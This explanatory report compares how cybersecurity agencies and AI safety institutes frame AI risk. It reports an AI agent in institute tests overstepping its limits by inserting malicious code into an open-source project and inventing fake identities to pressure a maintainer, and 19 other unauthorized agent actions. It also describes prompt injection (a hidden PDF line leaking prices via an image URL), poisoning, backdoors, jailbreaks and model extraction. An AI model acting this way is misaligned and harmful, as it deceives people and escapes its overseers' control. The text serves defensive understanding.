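# How national cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes frame AI risk

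## The two kinds of public body and what they mean by safety and security

Two kinds of public body advise governments on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Cybersecurity agencies protect a country's computer systems, and had long experience with networks, software and encryption before they took up AI. Safety institutes are newer, and the first dates from November 2023. They evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and report on what those models can do and how they behave. The two kinds of body now work on some of the same subjects and sometimes share staff, but they start with different ideas of what could go wrong, so their advice differs.

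An incident from 2026 would concern both kinds of body. During hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent (a model with tools and permissions that let it act without approval of each step) tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reported this from the institute's own account. A cybersecurity agency would call the incident an attempted software supply chain attack, launched from a test environment that could reach the outside world, while a safety institute would call it a model using a method nobody had asked for.

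Both descriptions are accurate, but they call for different fixes. If the problem is the outside connection, the testers should cut it. But if the problem is the method, they will learn little by cutting the connection about how the same model will behave in an office where it needs internet access to do its job. The case was not isolated. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the tests had permissive rules, which makes them weaker evidence about everyday use.

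### Who the bodies are and whom they can compel

| Body | Parent in December 2026 | Main audience | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI (Federal Office for Information Security), Germany | Federal Ministry of the Interior | Public authorities, companies, developers, consumers | Yes, over operators in critical sectors |
| ANSSI (National Agency for the Security of Information Systems), France | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, under the prime minister | State bodies, operators of vital services, companies | Yes, over operators of vital services |
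| NCSC (National Cyber Security Centre), UK | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Government, companies, the general public | No |
| CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), US | Department of Homeland Security | Federal agencies, infrastructure companies | Yes, over civilian federal agencies; mostly advice to companies |
| AI Security Institute, UK | Cabinet Office | Ministers and officials, AI developers | No |
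| CAISSI (Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), US | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | AI industry, federal agencies | No |

BSI has some of the strongest powers in the table. It can demand evidence of adequate security from operators in critical sectors and order them to fix faults. It can also warn the public against a product, as it did in March 2022 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In France, the prime minister can set binding security rules for operators "of vital importance", such as power and transport companies, and ANSSI checks that they comply. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair a known flaw by a fixed date. American companies, which own most of the country's infrastructure, mainly get alerts and guidance from it.

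The NCSC cannot issue orders. Sector regulators enforce British security rules, and the NCSC's influence comes from its expertise and access to intelligence. After an AI model broke into a hardened test network on every run, the NCSC told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a December 2026 bulletin from the British IT firm fromIT. Each organisation decides whether to redo its analysis.

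These legal powers bind the hospital, grid operator or ministry that runs a system, whether or not the system contains AI, and none is aimed at AI models as such. The agencies' published work on AI has the same focus. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the agency's activities, divides the subject into how attackers can target AI systems, how AI can improve IT security, and what new attacks AI makes possible. BSI's guides are for people who build or buy AI systems. One covers generative AI for companies and authorities, and another, written jointly with ANSSI, covers AI coding assistants.

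The safety institutes deal with the model's developer by consent. The US centre's tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under its previous name, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The UK institute has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test models before release. A developer can refuse both institutes access to an unreleased model.

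Consent matters less for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The American centre has assessed several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Of these public bodies, only the EU AI Office, which belongs to the same international network as the institutes, can do more than ask. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models on the European market and carry out evaluations, and breaches can cost a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

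### How the safety institutes changed names and homes

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce that started that April with £100 million. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the same summit and placed it inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union committed to a network of such institutes. The members vary widely. Japan's institute is a small team within a government agency for information technology, Singapore's is part of a university, and South Korea's belongs to a state electronics laboratory.

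The British and American institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute. He listed its priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and left out bias and freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

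CAISI became CAISSI in October 2026 as part of a wider change in federal vocabulary, and its earlier work carries the old name. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that the government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. In the centre's recent documents, "SI systems" therefore means ordinary commercial AI systems and does not imply that they surpass human ability.

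Both institutes have also moved closer to the head of government. In July 2026 the UK dissolved its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the AI Security Institute was first based, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also placed a new AI Taskforce, responsible for the government's overall AI strategy, at the centre of government. In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

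The American move is less formal. In October 2026 the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, so a cybersecurity official would help direct the staff of a safety institute. An Associated Press story the following month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described an informal reporting line. The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics quoted in the story fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the White House connection to bring it prominence and money.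 Both reports rely on unnamed officials, so the exact chain of command remains uncertain.

According to the same story, the centre was no longer publishing its research, and Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular models had stopped. The centre still issues guidance. NIST has since listed a CAISSI draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

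### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a hospital gives its receptionists an AI assistant that reads incoming letters and books appointments.

A *threat model* is an explicit account of what needs protection, from whom or what, and how harm could reach it. The hospital's might list patient records as the thing to protect, data thieves as the danger, and incoming letters as the route. In an attack called prompt injection, a thief could hide instructions in a letter, and the assistant might follow them as if they came from a receptionist.

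Information security protects three properties, and the hospital needs all of them. *Confidentiality* means keeping information secret, so the assistant must not reveal one patient's diagnosis to another. *Integrity* means keeping information correct, and it is lost if an intruder secretly alters the appointment records. *Availability* means people have access when they need it, and it is lost if someone floods the assistant with so many requests that receptionists cannot book appointments.

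A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm whether or not anyone intends it. If the assistant can cancel operations without human confirmation, that is a hazard even when nobody is attacking the system. *Misuse* is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad purpose, such as a clerk who has the assistant write letters that trick patients into paying false bills. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues aims or methods that its developers and users did not want. For example, the assistant might be told to shorten the waiting list and do so by removing every patient who is slow to reply.

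### The usual distinction, and where it fails

Engineers commonly separate safety from security by asking whether anyone intends harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, so that confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved. In the paper's terms, a security problem has a valuable asset, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary do so.

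They explain why the difference matters with an example from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives, *m′*. If noise on the line has changed some of the bits, CRC(*m′*) will almost certainly differ from *S*, and Bob can ask Alice to resend the message. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could replace the message with her own and attach the correct checksum for it, and Bob would notice nothing. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Both methods are meant to ensure that Bob receives the message Alice sent, but Eve, unlike noise, can adapt to the defence, so a method that works very well against accidents can be worthless against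 an opponent.

The lesson also applies to AI. A driverless car that misreads a sign in heavy rain needs better perception, while one that a hacker can steer from a laptop needs better access control. Lin and colleagues point out that the two problems also affect each other, since a hacked car may crash just like a badly designed one.

The distinction between safety and security breaks down for misuse. In the hospital clerk example, the assistant wrote a fluent letter on request, as it is meant to. Nobody broke into it, the records are still secret and correct, and the service is running, so all three security properties are intact. It also seems not to be a safety failure, because the clerk intended the harm. The hospital and the developer did not intend it, but that does not make it an accident, any more than a burglary is an accident because the householder did not intend it. The clerk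 could be called a malicious insider, a type of adversary that Lin and colleagues list, but the clerk is after the patients' money and has left the AI system unharmed.

Lin and colleagues recognize the difficulty and place misuse where safety and security overlap. Their examples make the distinction look clearer than it is, because each contains a fault that identifies which field it belongs to. In the safety example, a model gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data. In the security example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a model's filters and obtain malicious code. The clerk's case involves neither a gap in training data nor a bypassed filter. The paper's summary for chatbots puts avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing deliberate misuse for malicious code under security, so a request for a working computer virus falls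 under both.

Safeguards, the measures in or around a model that are meant to prevent harmful use, complicate the sorting further. Suppose two models can write the same virus, but only one is trained to refuse. A criminal can get the virus from that model with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should refuse, and from the other simply by asking. The intent and the virus are the same in both cases, but only the jailbreak looks like an attack on a system. That difference comes from the developer's earlier decision about whether to train the model to refuse, so the definition cannot depend on intent alone.

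The UK institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" is, by itself, poor evidence that its threat model changed. Every priority on Kyle's 2025 list is a form of misuse, the category that both words cover, so the institute could change its name and still test whether models help people make weapons or break into networks.

The agent that targeted the open-source project does not fit the distinction neatly either, but in the opposite way. It used deception and invented identities, as an adversary would, though no human had told it to. The agent was neither a victim nor a target, and official definitions of an AI incident do not clearly cover such a case. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a talk on revising the US government's incident response guide, Nelson (2026) noted that AI as the "victim or target" fits a working definition shared with a CISA playbook.

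The distinction is even less clear in German, because *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. BSI's full German name, Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, could be translated either way. Engineers who need to distinguish the two add a qualifier, as in *funktionale Sicherheit* for protection against malfunction and *Informationssicherheit* for protection of information, or they borrow the English words. Germany's new AI Safety and Security Institute, which draws staff from BSI, uses both English words. On its English pages, BSI describes autonomous driving as a "safety-relevant" field in one passage and counts it among "security-relevant tasks" in another. Its work on driving also crosses the line that Lin and colleagues draw between the two, because the agency wants traffic-sign recognition to keep working in bad weather and when signs are dirty or damaged, even if no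 attacker is involved.

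## The cybersecurity agencies' case: AI is an IT system to be secured

BSI, ANSSI, the NCSC and CISA have unequal powers, but they all begin their advice on AI by observing that a chatbot or a fraud detector is a program. It runs on servers that somebody administers, depends on third-party libraries, and exchanges data over networks that attackers have been breaking into for decades. In *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), France's ANSSI and partners from 18 other countries therefore treat AI systems as software that faces the same threats as any other information system, and they consider existing good practice still widely effective.

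The argument is strong largely because attackers tend to choose the easiest route. A thief who wants a company's documents could spend weeks looking for a prompt that makes its chatbot reveal them, but stealing an administrator's password may be quicker and yields everything at once. Defences against stolen passwords already exist, as do staff who know how to run them. ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, led guidance for organisations that use AI, which CISA, the NCSC and BSI co-signed. The guidance first advises these organisations to put in place the security framework they should already be following. They can require a second login factor or close an unused connection without predicting what next year's model will be able to do.

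*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (ASD's ACSC, 2023), which the Australian centre published with the NCSC, CISA and others, warns that AI systems have novel vulnerabilities in addition to the standard ones. BSI concedes that standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to modern AI systems, because their structure is different. A reviewer can see what an ordinary program will do by reading it line by line, but cannot read in the same way the billions of numbers, learned from training data, that determine a trained model's behaviour. The agencies therefore call for familiar controls for everything around the model and additional ones for its data, inputs and outputs.

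### A threat model for a company chatbot

Suppose a pump manufacturer gives its staff a chatbot that answers questions from the company's own documents. For each question, a search component looks through contracts, manuals and personnel files, picks the passages that seem relevant, and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The company rents the model from a provider. The chatbot can also send emails on a user's behalf.

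The company first identifies what it has to protect. The documents are the obvious asset, but the chatbot creates others. To search by meaning, the system converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding and stores it in an index. *Generative AI Models*, BSI's catalogue of risks (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), points out that an attacker with access to the embeddings and enough examples of texts paired with their embeddings can train a model to reconstruct the original text. A company might guard the index less carefully because it looks unreadable. The chat logs are an asset too, since staff questions reveal what the company is working on.

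BSI defines an attacker as anyone who deliberately tries to disrupt a system, get information not meant for them, or trigger actions or use resources without permission. That includes a competitor seeking pump designs and an employee curious about colleagues' salaries. The model's provider is not an attacker under this definition, even though the company depends on it and it may be able to read what staff type in.

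The third step is to follow the data through the system and ask where each of these people could get in.

| Point of entry | What an attacker could do | Property at risk | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and administrator accounts | Log in with a stolen password and copy everything | All three | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login, separate environments, logging |
| The question box | Coax the chatbot into quoting another department's files | Confidentiality | Search only documents that this user may open |
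| The document store | Add a file with false facts or hidden instructions | Integrity, then confidentiality | Limits on who can add files, checks on incoming text |
| Model files and software libraries | Supply a version with malicious code | All three | Trusted suppliers, signatures, scanning in isolation |
| The email function | Make the chatbot send data out | Confidentiality | Minimal rights, a confirmation button for each email |
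| Any open interface | Send a flood of expensive requests | Availability | Limits on requests and computing time |

Running the question box's search with the user's own permissions is the best example of an old method defeating a new attack. If the user isn't allowed to see a salary file, the file never reaches the model, and no wording of the question can extract it. This protection doesn't require a more reliable model. If the company instead wrote a rule into the chatbot's instructions never to show salary files to anyone outside personnel, the search would still fetch the file, and a clever user could try to get the model to reveal its contents. Alt and colleagues advise against implementing access rights through textual instructions for this reason.

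Permissions help less when the user is allowed to read everything involved. Suppose a supplier sends a PDF offer containing a line of white text on a white background. The line instructs the chatbot to end its answer with an image and to write the other suppliers' prices into the image's web address. When a buyer asks the chatbot to compare offers, it follows the hidden instruction, and the buyer's computer sends the prices to the attacker's server by loading the image. The buyer was allowed to see the prices, so the company needs a further barrier, such as blocking images from outside addresses. Whether anyone can stop a model from obeying such a line is a separate dispute.

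Some routine security measures have new uses in AI systems. A company that trains its own model can back up its training data and restore a clean copy if someone tampers with it, although ASD's ACSC and its partners note that such backups take considerable resources. Logs can show bursts of repetitive prompts, a possible sign of an automated attack.

### How attackers target AI systems

ANSSI and its partners sort AI-specific attacks into poisoning, evasion and extraction. BSI uses nearly the same division but calls extraction "privacy attacks". Supply-chain compromise cuts across these categories because it is a way into the system that can lead to several kinds of damage.

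**Data poisoning** violates integrity by changing the data a model learns from, so that it learns something false. Developers collect much of their training text automatically from the internet, so a person who controls or hacks a web page can alter it before it is collected. A subtle version plants a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular word or image appears in the input, and then give the answer the attacker chose. Testers rarely find a backdoor because they don't know which word or image triggers it. When a developer uses customers' ratings to adjust a model, attackers can also poison it by submitting ratings in large numbers.

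ANSSI and its partners think that poisoning training data takes considerable effort, since developers have become better at resisting it, but is especially dangerous where a model sorts images for medical or physical security purposes. An easier variant is more worrying for the pump manufacturer, because someone who can add a false maintenance sheet to the document store can change the chatbot's answers without altering the model or its training.

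**Evasion** also violates integrity, but the attacker changes the input rather than the model. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a music service that uses AI to check uploads for copyright. A user speeds up a protected song just enough to pass the check, and listeners still recognise the tune. With language models, attackers use misspellings, look-alike characters or strings of nonsense that they refine until the attack works. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are also evasion attacks. In November 2025, BSI published a separate guide to evasion attacks for developers and IT managers who run a ready-made language model. According to Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the guide's countermeasures make attacks harder and limit the damage but do not guarantee immunity.

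**Extraction** violates confidentiality. The attacker queries a model until it reveals its training data or enough of its behaviour to copy. In November 2023, researchers found that telling ChatGPT to repeat a word forever made it output memorised training data at a far higher rate than usual, including details about identifiable people. Alt and colleagues describe an attacker who has a large model summarise thousands of texts, uses the results to train a small model to copy it, and sells the small model's summaries at a lower price.

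Model theft of this kind is hard to describe in the usual security terms because access control did not fail. The copyist made only requests that customers are allowed to make and received only answers that the service provides. Defenders therefore have to look at the pattern of requests. One method in BSI's catalogue makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before each answer, and the puzzles get harder the more that user has already learned about the model. An ordinary customer hardly notices the puzzles, but a copyist has to do more and more computation to solve them.

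**Supply-chain compromise** first violates integrity, but it can lead to any other kind of violation. Some file formats for model parameters can carry code that runs when a computer loads them. The 2023 guidelines therefore tell companies to treat third-party models as untrusted code and to scan and isolate them. Developers should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint or signature of each model file so that users can check that nobody has altered it. A fingerprint alone has the same weakness as the checksum on Alice's message to Bob. A signature avoids this weakness as long as the developer keeps the signing key secret, and the agencies call good key management essential. Even a valid signature proves only that the file is the one the developer released, so users could still get a model trained on poisoned data.

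Another of BSI's examples shows how attackers can exploit an ordinary AI mistake. A coding model sometimes recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker notices an invented name that the model tends to repeat and publishes a malicious package under that name. The next programmer with the same problem gets the same recommendation and installs the malware. BSI lists this under misuse rather than attacks because the attacker didn't break into anything.

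Agencies in the G7 countries are working on a common "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of a system's components, to address supply chain risks. In *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a talk on BSI's international work, Kühn (2025) described the list's minimum contents as already agreed and its practical implementation as still to come.

### The 2023 guidelines

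The agencies' common position dates from November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. The NCSC and CISA led work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, and agencies from 18 countries, including BSI and ANSSI, signed them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also contributed. The guidelines are for providers, meaning anyone who puts an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. The agencies assign most responsibility to providers because users can seldom see enough of a system to judge its risks. Under the guidelines, a provider should make the safest setting the default and tell users plainly about any risks it passes on to them.

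The advice follows a system through four stages of its life.

In *secure design*, the provider first asks whether AI is the right tool for the task. It draws up a threat model, which should include the effects on users and wider society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". A simpler model may be preferable to a larger one if its outputs are easier to understand. If the AI can change files or send instructions to other systems, the provider restricts its actions and adds fail-safes where necessary. Users have to opt in to the riskier functions.

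Under *secure development*, the provider should hold suppliers to its own standards, keep track of models, data, prompts and logs, and record where the training data came from and how the system might fail. It should also manage "technical debt", the shortcuts that save time at first but create more work later. The agencies expect AI projects to build up a lot of this debt because development is fast and the field lacks settled interfaces.

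For *secure deployment*, the provider protects the servers and the model, watches for attempts to extract information through queries, and prepares for incidents, assuming that some will happen. It releases the system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

*Secure operation and maintenance* continues as long as the system runs. The provider monitors inputs and outputs, shares what it learns from incidents, and tests each major update as a new version. An ordinary software update comes with a list of changes, but such a list would not show every change in a model's behavior. When the pump manufacturer's provider replaces the model, a chatbot that ignored a hidden instruction last month may follow it this month.

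Most of this would be familiar to an experienced software engineer because the agencies deliberately aligned the guidelines with existing practice for secure software. This made agreement among 18 countries easier and lets a company assign the work to people it already employs. It also leaves the guidelines imprecise. They call for "appropriate" controls but do not define how much is enough, so two companies could both claim to follow them after doing very different amounts of work. The agencies left the question of what counts as proof to later certification schemes.

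### The joint risk analysis of February 2025

ANSSI prepared its risk analysis for the AI Action Summit in Paris and built it on the 2023 guidelines. It covers the cybersecurity of AI systems and leaves aside AI as a weapon or as a defence, apart from a short warning that AI already helps attackers with phishing, searches for vulnerabilities and malicious code. The core is a set of five scenarios:

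- Attackers take over the infrastructure that hosts or manages the AI system, by exploiting common technical, organisational or human weaknesses.
- They exploit a weakness at a supplier, for instance in an open-source library.
- They use the connections between the AI system and other systems to move from one to the next. Indirect prompt injection belongs here.
- People and organisations fail. Staff trust the system too much, use AI tools that the IT department hasn't approved, or can no longer do the work themselves when the AI breaks down.
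- The AI gives wrong answers because someone has tampered with the database it learned from.

Only the last of these is entirely specific to machine learning, and the first two could apply to an accounting program. This supports the claim that most of the danger is familiar, at least for the routes that the agencies take seriously. The fourth is also notable because it needs no attacker.

Based on these scenarios, the signatories advise organisations to adjust an AI system's autonomy to the importance of what it does, require human approval where the stakes call for it, and keep only the connections the task requires. The checklist in the appendix more bluntly advises organisations to limit the use of AI to automate critical actions on other systems, and to have a way to keep working at a reduced level with the AI switched off. The signatories also ask governments to support dialogue between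 cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, with clearly defined responsibilities on each side.

Risk analysts usually estimate how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. In the document, ANSSI and its partners describe what could happen and occasionally remark on an attack's difficulty, but they give no frequencies and don't rank the scenarios. A company that can afford only two improvements therefore can't tell from the document which two to make. The agencies' claim that familiar attacks predominate also rests on their considerable experience rather than on published counts.

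BSI and the NCSC signed the risk analysis, but neither CISA nor any other American agency did. Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Israel, Czechia, Chile and Nigeria had also joined the 2023 guidelines but did not join the analysis, while nine countries, including India and the Netherlands, joined for the first time. The American absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because the analysis builds on guidelines that CISA had led and contradicts none of them. The politics of the summit may have contributed, but they don't fully explain the absence. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's main declaration, yet the NCSC signed the risk analysis.

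### How the four agencies differ

BSI's catalogue *Generative AI Models*, last updated in January 2025, lists 28 numbered risks and 20 countermeasures for text, image and video generators. BSI attributes nine of the risks to proper use, seven to misuse and twelve to attacks. A table shows which countermeasures reduce each risk. BSI uses "should" for steps it strongly advises and "can" for sensible extras. The catalogue is the most detailed of the agencies' texts and the easiest to work through item by item.

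Details also go out of date. The same version includes the judgement that language models had not noticeably increased malware, because successful malware takes expertise that AI could hardly replace. In late 2026 the NCSC warned that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, and that warning applies to this passage too.

BSI's more ambitious idea is zero trust, a term that predates chatbots. NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, a German government notice, describes it as a design that assumes a breach from the start and gives every entity in the infrastructure minimal rights. Older office networks let anyone who got past the perimeter move about freely, whereas zero trust also controls access at each point inside.

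In 2025 BSI and ANSSI applied this to language models in a joint paper with six design principles, each with risk scenarios and countermeasures. Kühn summarised the message for system architects and operators: blind trust in a model's output is dangerous, and fully autonomous operation without human supervision is not advisable. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), ANSSI's own notice of the paper, mainly recommends limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision.

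Zero trust treats the model itself as one more untrusted entity. An operator who designs a system this way doesn't have to know whether a strange output comes from an attacker, a flaw in training or chance. The security approach therefore also covers an AI that misbehaves without being attacked, and the agencies use the same reasoning in their 2026 guidance on agents.

ANSSI pays more attention to where an AI system runs and on whom it depends. The self-assessment in its joint analysis covers suppliers' reputation and finances, whether a cloud service is necessary, and whether the organisation could take its data back and leave. The analysis also recommends that architects plan for growth so that it doesn't weaken security. In its own 2024 recommendations for generative AI, ANSSI prefers that organisations deploying AI in a public cloud choose a host with its SecNumCloud qualification, which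 includes protection against access under foreign law. This emphasis suits an agency that supervises operators of vital services. Even if a power company's chatbot works perfectly, the company could be in trouble if its host goes bankrupt or a foreign court orders the host to hand over the data.

The NCSC's advice follows research most closely. Its *Principles for the Security of Machine Learning* explain how a model's architecture affects its security, and the 2023 guidelines refer readers to them for details. The guidelines also cite academic work on stealing models through their public interfaces and on recovering training data, and advise providers to revisit their choice of model as the research advances. British organisations also have a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity. Its companion, the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*,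 refers developers to American, Singaporean and industry guidance, including CISA's.

CISA concentrates on infrastructure. In May 2025 it published advice on AI data security with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners that included the NCSC. The advice covers data from unreliable suppliers, maliciously altered data, and "data drift", in which the world gradually stops resembling the data a model learned from. Drift can happen without an attacker. For example, a model that predicts electricity demand will become less accurate as more households buy heat pumps, and the grid operator has to notice the errors.

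CISA and the Australian centre also led work on principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical processes such as valves and turbines. Kühn lists the principles among BSI's joint publications of 2025. Under the principles, operators should understand the AI before they introduce it, check whether the particular use is justified, set up governance for it, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. Operational technology needs separate advice because attacks on it can have physical effects. Hidden instructions can make the pump manufacturer's chatbot leak prices while it only reads manuals, but can make it open a valve if someone connects it to the controls of a customer's pumping station.

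These are differences of emphasis, and the agencies sign each other's documents. A company that followed BSI's catalogue would find little new in ANSSI's checklist.

### Harm from a system that nobody has breached

Suppose the pump manufacturer has done everything the agencies recommend. A technician asks the chatbot for the maximum pressure of an old pump. The manual is missing from the document store, and the chatbot answers "16 bar" when the true figure is 10 bar. The technician sets the pump to 15 bar and it bursts.

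As with the hospital clerk's false bills, nobody broke into anything. Nobody had tampered with the information either, so calling the wrong answer a failure of integrity would broaden the term. If integrity also required an AI system's answers to be right, every fault in AI would become a security fault, and engineers could no longer use the term to decide which controls to apply. The objection that a perfectly secured system can still do harm is therefore correct, though limited.

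The agencies never claimed that security alone makes AI safe. In the 2023 guidelines, ASD's ACSC and its partners call cyber security a "necessary precondition" for safety, fairness and reliability, and they put tests of safety and fairness out of scope. Their reading list includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation with a very different outlook. The agencies have good reason to call security necessary, because a safety test's results apply only to the model that was tested. If an intruder later alters the model's parameters, the results no longer apply to the model in use.

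The agencies also consider risks that involve no attacker. The first nine risks in BSI's catalogue arise when people use AI properly and with no harmful intent. They include invented facts, biased outputs, insecure program code, and "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system because it sounds convincing. The burst pump case fits these categories.

Their most substantial reply is that many security controls limit harm whatever its cause. Alt and colleagues note that language models don't reliably distinguish instructions from other text. A model summarising an online recipe may therefore take "order more flour" as a command and, if it can shop, buy the flour. A confirmation button lets the user stop the purchase, whether the sentence was written by a cook or a fraudster. ANSSI and its partners likewise recommend human approval as a protection against both cyber risks and the unreliability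 of AI models.

According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, BSI president Claudia Plattner called AI companies' voluntary commitments insufficient in October 2026 and asked for technical regulation that settles who owns an AI, what its task is and what it is allowed to do. Regulators could check these points without first agreeing on why a model misbehaves.

The reply works well for actions but less well for answers. The chatbot needed no special permission to name a pressure limit, because answering questions is its job, and the company could not remove that function and still have a chatbot. BSI acknowledges in general terms that some risks remain even after every countermeasure, because they stem from the models themselves and removing them would limit what the models can do. For critical uses, BSI recommends that people check the output against other sources. This is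 easier when a chatbot displays the passages behind its answer, and a technician who saw no manual among them might have become suspicious. But the same catalogue warns that people stop checking systems that are usually right, so human review, though a real safeguard, tends to weaken as the AI improves.

This approach has even more difficulty with harm to outsiders. The pump manufacturer draws up its threat model to protect itself, its staff and its customers. Someone who asks a public chatbot for help with malware threatens none of them, and doesn't harm the chatbot's operator either. BSI says such misuse is not an attack on AI in the sense of IT security, since the model is working as designed. The catalogue offers countermeasures, including filters and temporary blocks on users whose requests keep triggering them, but BSI admits that an exhaustive filter is difficult to build.

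How good a model's filters need to be depends on what the model can do. A leaky filter is a nuisance if the model can only repeat textbook knowledge, but it endangers people who have never used the model if that model can plan an attack on a power grid. Least privilege can keep a chatbot away from salary files, but only testing can show how much a model would help someone with bad intentions.

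## The safety institutes' case: test what the model can do and tends to do

The safety institutes argue that some dangers come from what a model can do and tends to do. A model keeps its abilities, and to some extent its tendencies, wherever someone installs it. The developer of the model behind the pump manufacturer's chatbot, for example, rents the same model to thousands of other customers. If the model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can explain this to any of them, and the pump manufacturer's passwords, permissions and logs won't prevent it.

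Governments also have trouble judging a model from outside. Officials can try the public version, but its safeguards hide some of the model's capabilities. They can read the developer's test results, but the developer chooses which ones to publish. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, says the UK institute's research addresses "significant insight gaps" between industry, governments, academia and the public. According to ABC News, the American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes standards, whereas safety testing of AI models has relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

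The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, explains why a government that waits for the first serious incident before regulating may act too late. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so an ability that only one company's model has today will later appear in many models, some of them poorly protected. Good safeguards on the leading models give defenders time to prepare before that happens. The institute calls this time an "adaptation buffer".

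The report put open models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model acquired a dangerous ability in January, an open model might have it between May and September. Anyone could then download that model and cheaply remove its safeguards, and the developer could not fix the copies. A government that learned of the ability in January would have a few months to warn laboratories or improve disease surveillance, but one that waited for an incident might have no time. The estimate is rough because two measures gave different results. An index of well-known benchmarks gave a gap of four months, while tests of how long a task a model can complete gave up to eight. The institute suspects the results differ because developers of open models tune them for the well-known benchmarks, or because these models struggle more with long tasks.

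### What the UK institute studies

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced models make worse. Cybersecurity agencies, by contrast, tend to start with attacks they already know. The institute has roughly 100 employees, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

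The agenda puts chemical and biological misuse under "dual-use science", because the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone make a weapon. The institute keeps the details of this work out of the agenda. By May 2025 it had built more than 80 automated tests for cyber misuse, and it works with the NCSC to decide which attack scenarios matter.

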